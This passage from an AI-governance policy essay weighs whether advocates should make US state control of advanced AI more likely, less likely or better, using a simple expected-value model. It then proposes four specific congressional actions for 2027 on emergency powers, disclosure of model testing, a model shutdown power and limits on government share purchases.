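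Muehlhauser still thought a few goals were clearly worthwhile, including some technical safety research and teaching people how hard it is to be sure that an advanced AI system is safe. He advised others to build expertise and credibility in governments or leading companies, so that they could act once the right goals became clearer. He guessed who would make many of the most important decisions: technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, and companies with enormous computing power. His argument therefore supports the claim that it is unclear whether advocacy would help or do harm more than the claim that no identifiable person can act.

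He also applied a demanding standard, judging goals by their effect on humanity's long-term future. Legislators do not usually hold an inspection law to that standard. A rule that makes model weights harder to steal could be worth passing even if nobody can predict its effects over centuries.

To find out how much experts agreed, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 229 people in October and November 2022, of whom 107 (47 per cent) replied. Its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, as well as their overall plan for managing advanced AI, their estimate of the risk, and when they expected the technology to arrive. Rethink Priorities shares the results only with people who request access, so the survey offers no public evidence on whether experts agreed. But the list of goals shows that researchers could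 name dozens more specific than "support state control".

The survey also took place just before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022. A member of the Rethink Priorities team later wrote that ChatGPT and the events after it had changed the field greatly, partly by creating opportunities to change policy, and that newer readers might notice odd omissions.

By December 2026, the people who can act are much easier to name. Democrats will choose every committee chair from January, though they cannot override a veto on their own. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that more than two dozen House members have joined a cross-party AI safety caucus, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

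Some open decisions are small enough for one person to make. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. An advocate could try to persuade him, and whether he signed would be public.

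An action can be as simple as changing a date in a law. On 17 June 2026 Representative Gary Palmer of Alabama drafted the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would have moved the expiry of the Defense Production Act from 2026 to 2031. The stopgap bill in the Congressional Record (2026) still had to replace the 2026 date, which shows that the amendment had not become law by September. If it had, anyone who wanted to amend the Act would have lost their best opportunity for five years.

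Policy changes are easier to observe than their effects on safety. Advocates can see within days whether a clause has entered a bill, but it may take years to learn whether it changes how officials behave, and nobody may ever know whether it prevented a disaster. The clause might also have passed without their campaign. Advocates can reduce this uncertainty by writing down beforehand how likely they think the clause is to pass without it, ideally with estimates from people who have no stake in the outcome.

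Most public policy has the same weakness, including the civilian control of atomic energy that scientists won in 1946. Historians can show that the scientists delayed a bill, but not whether the delay made nuclear war less likely. If that uncertainty is a reason to do nothing about AI, it is also a reason to do nothing in most other areas of public policy.

### Improving control or changing its likelihood

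Davidson and Hadshar suggest that people can act without knowing whether a single project would be better than several. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of a single project matters more than whether there is one, so people should improve whichever arrangement comes. For example, a single project could train and test models while private companies adapted and sold them. If there were several projects, each could be required to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

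The earlier model of yearly chances can show when this advice is right. Suppose state control is worth +1 if it turns out well and −1 if it turns out badly, and no control before AGI is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that control would turn out well, the expected value of control, if it happens, is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. When *p* is 55 per cent, this is only 0.10.

In the model, a campaign that raised the yearly chance of control from 5 to 6 per cent added 3.4 percentage points to the chance of control over four years. If control has a 55 per cent chance of being good, that increase is worth 0.034 × 0.10, or about 0.003. Another campaign might leave the four-year chance at 18.5 per cent but raise the value of control by 0.05, which is equivalent to raising the chance that it is good from 55 to 57.5 per cent. That would be worth 0.185 × 0.05, or about 0.009, almost three times as much.

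Making control more likely is better than improving it only when 0.034 × (2*p* − 1) exceeds 0.009, which requires more than about 64 per cent confidence that control would be good. For an opponent, cutting the yearly chance of control from 5 to 4 per cent would lower the four-year chance by 3.5 points. This is better than improving control only for someone who thinks control has less than about a 37 per cent chance of being good. Between those two figures, improving control is the best of the three options.

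The result depends heavily on how much improvement a campaign can achieve.

| Improvement if control comes | Making control less likely is best below | Making control more likely is best above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47% | 53% |
| 0.025 | 43% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 37% | 64% |
| 0.10 | 23% | 77% |

These figures assume that all three campaigns cost the same, but nobody has measured what any of them would cost. Improvement would look even better if drafting good protections took a tenth of the money needed to change a president's mind, and would usually look worse if it took ten times as much. The figures also assume that AGI arrives in four years, that the state takes control all at once, and that each campaign changes only one thing.

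The result also depends on +1 and −1 being the same size. If bad control were twice as harmful as good control is useful, someone 55 per cent confident that state control would turn out well should want less of it, because its expected value would be 0.55 − 0.90, or −0.35. A permanent dictatorship might easily be that much worse than the alternative, so advocates need to consider how good or bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

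Protections can also make control more likely, since some legislators would trust a commission with powers they would deny to a president. In the model, the benefit of the protections usually outweighs this side effect. Even if they added the full 3.4 percentage points to the likelihood of control, anyone who gave the original version at least about a 34 per cent chance of being good would still expect them to do more good than harm.

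But the advice doesn't suit everyone. Suppose someone who agrees with Barnett and Scher gives a national project a 10 per cent chance of turning out well. To them, making the project 3.5 percentage points less likely is worth about 0.028, three times as much as the 0.05 improvement is worth. They therefore have more reason to try to prevent a national project than to work on how it is organised.

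The advice also assumes that improvements last, which Davidson and Hadshar themselves doubt. If leaders could drop every protection in the first emergency, there would be almost no improvement. An advocate who chooses this approach should therefore prefer protections that other people can enforce without the project's cooperation.

### Four actions to replace two slogans

Much of what an advocate could ask for in early 2027 depends on the congressional calendar. Government funding and the Defense Production Act both expire on 11 December. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify* reports that negotiators are working on a three-month funding package running into late March. If they extend the Act with it, as they did in September, the Act will come up for renewal again early in the new Congress.

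The annual defence bill is a less certain route. Congress has passed one for 65 years in a row, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), and AI is among the issues still under negotiation. But the Senate never passed its own version, and Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports growing fears among lawmakers that the bill will fail this time. Advocates who miss one deadline will usually get another. The Defense Production Act, for example, has been renewed at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

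The table turns "support" and "oppose" into four actions. The dates are examples, except for the March deadlines, which follow the funding package now under discussion.

| Action | Actor | Tool | Deadline | Visible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require Congress to approve lasting use of emergency powers over AI | Representative Warren Davidson, sponsor of the House renewal bill | Amendment to the Defense Production Act | Late March 2027 | The clause is in the renewed Act, or a recorded vote rejects it |
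| Disclose the federal testing framework and every restriction on a model | Incoming chair of the Senate Commerce Committee | Written request, then a subpoena | 31 March 2027 | The committee receives the documents, or the department refuses |
| Create an emergency power to shut down a model | Representatives Lieu and Moran | A new version of the AI Kill Switch Act | Committee vote by 30 June 2027 | The vote, and the list of triggers in the text |
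| Bar spending on shares in frontier developers without a new act of Congress | Senator Rounds or Senator King | Restriction in the funding law | Late March 2027 | The clause is in the law, and no purchase follows |

The approval amendment would fit naturally into the US House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would let a president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for one year. The president could then add up to 180 days without Congress's agreement, by reporting to Congress that the extension was essential to national defence. The amendment would instead end the power on a set date unless both chambers voted to continue it.

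Congress can now end a declared emergency against a president's wishes only by overriding his veto. If a power instead needed Congress's approval to continue, opponents could end it by doing nothing. A president might threaten to veto the whole renewal to avoid that requirement, but he would lose most of the Act if he vetoed it.

Many people who disagree about state control could accept the amendment. Supporters would keep the president's ability to act fast, and opponents would gain a chance to stop a temporary order from becoming permanent. But someone who thinks a government project is the only safe option could fear that Congress would deadlock at a dangerous moment, and that the chips would then go back to companies that were racing each other.

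Disclosure is the request most useful to both sides of the debate over state control. Supporters need to know whether the testing works, and opponents need to know whether officials are using it to favour certain companies. Publishing the tests in full could help developers train models to pass them or help hackers find weaknesses, but the committee could withhold the parts that carry those risks. An early request would be more useful because, as Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press, more powerful models are harder to oversee.

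Support for the shutdown power would depend on whether people trust officials with it. Barnett and Scher want governments to be able to stop dangerous AI, while Thierer would probably see the power as a new way to pressure companies. Still, it should attract more agreement than a national project, because it creates no monopoly and leaves the developers separate. Lau and colleagues mention a group of business leaders that has called for a power to halt the deployment of models with catastrophic risks. Some opponents might accept the power if its triggers were narrower, and wider coverage might win over people who worry about unreleased models.

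The spending restriction would divide people most clearly, because it makes one form of control harder. Anyone who wants the public to own part of the industry has reason to oppose it. The House renewal bill offers a possible compromise. It would bar the government from buying shares under the Act if the purchase would bring its holding in a company to 15 per cent or more. For smaller purchases, officials would first have to report that the company could not raise money privately on reasonable terms. But the limit covers only purchases under one part of the Act, so officials might still acquire shares through other programmes, as they did with Intel.

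Small details could still change what these actions achieve. The same House bill would require companies to bring any lawsuit over the Act in the D.C. Circuit, the court that upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Someone who read only a summary might support the bill for its time limit without noticing that it also takes away a company's choice of court.

The drafters of the approval amendment would have to write two difficult definitions. The House bill's time limit applies to a "material", while the Act's allocation power also covers services and facilities, so officials could argue that the limit does not apply when they reassign a working data centre. The drafters would also have to define when an order is "over AI". An order that gave the Pentagon priority access to advanced chips could stop a developer's next training run without mentioning AI. The drafters could cover every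 order that affects more than a certain amount of computing power, but that number, like the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, might be out of date within a year.
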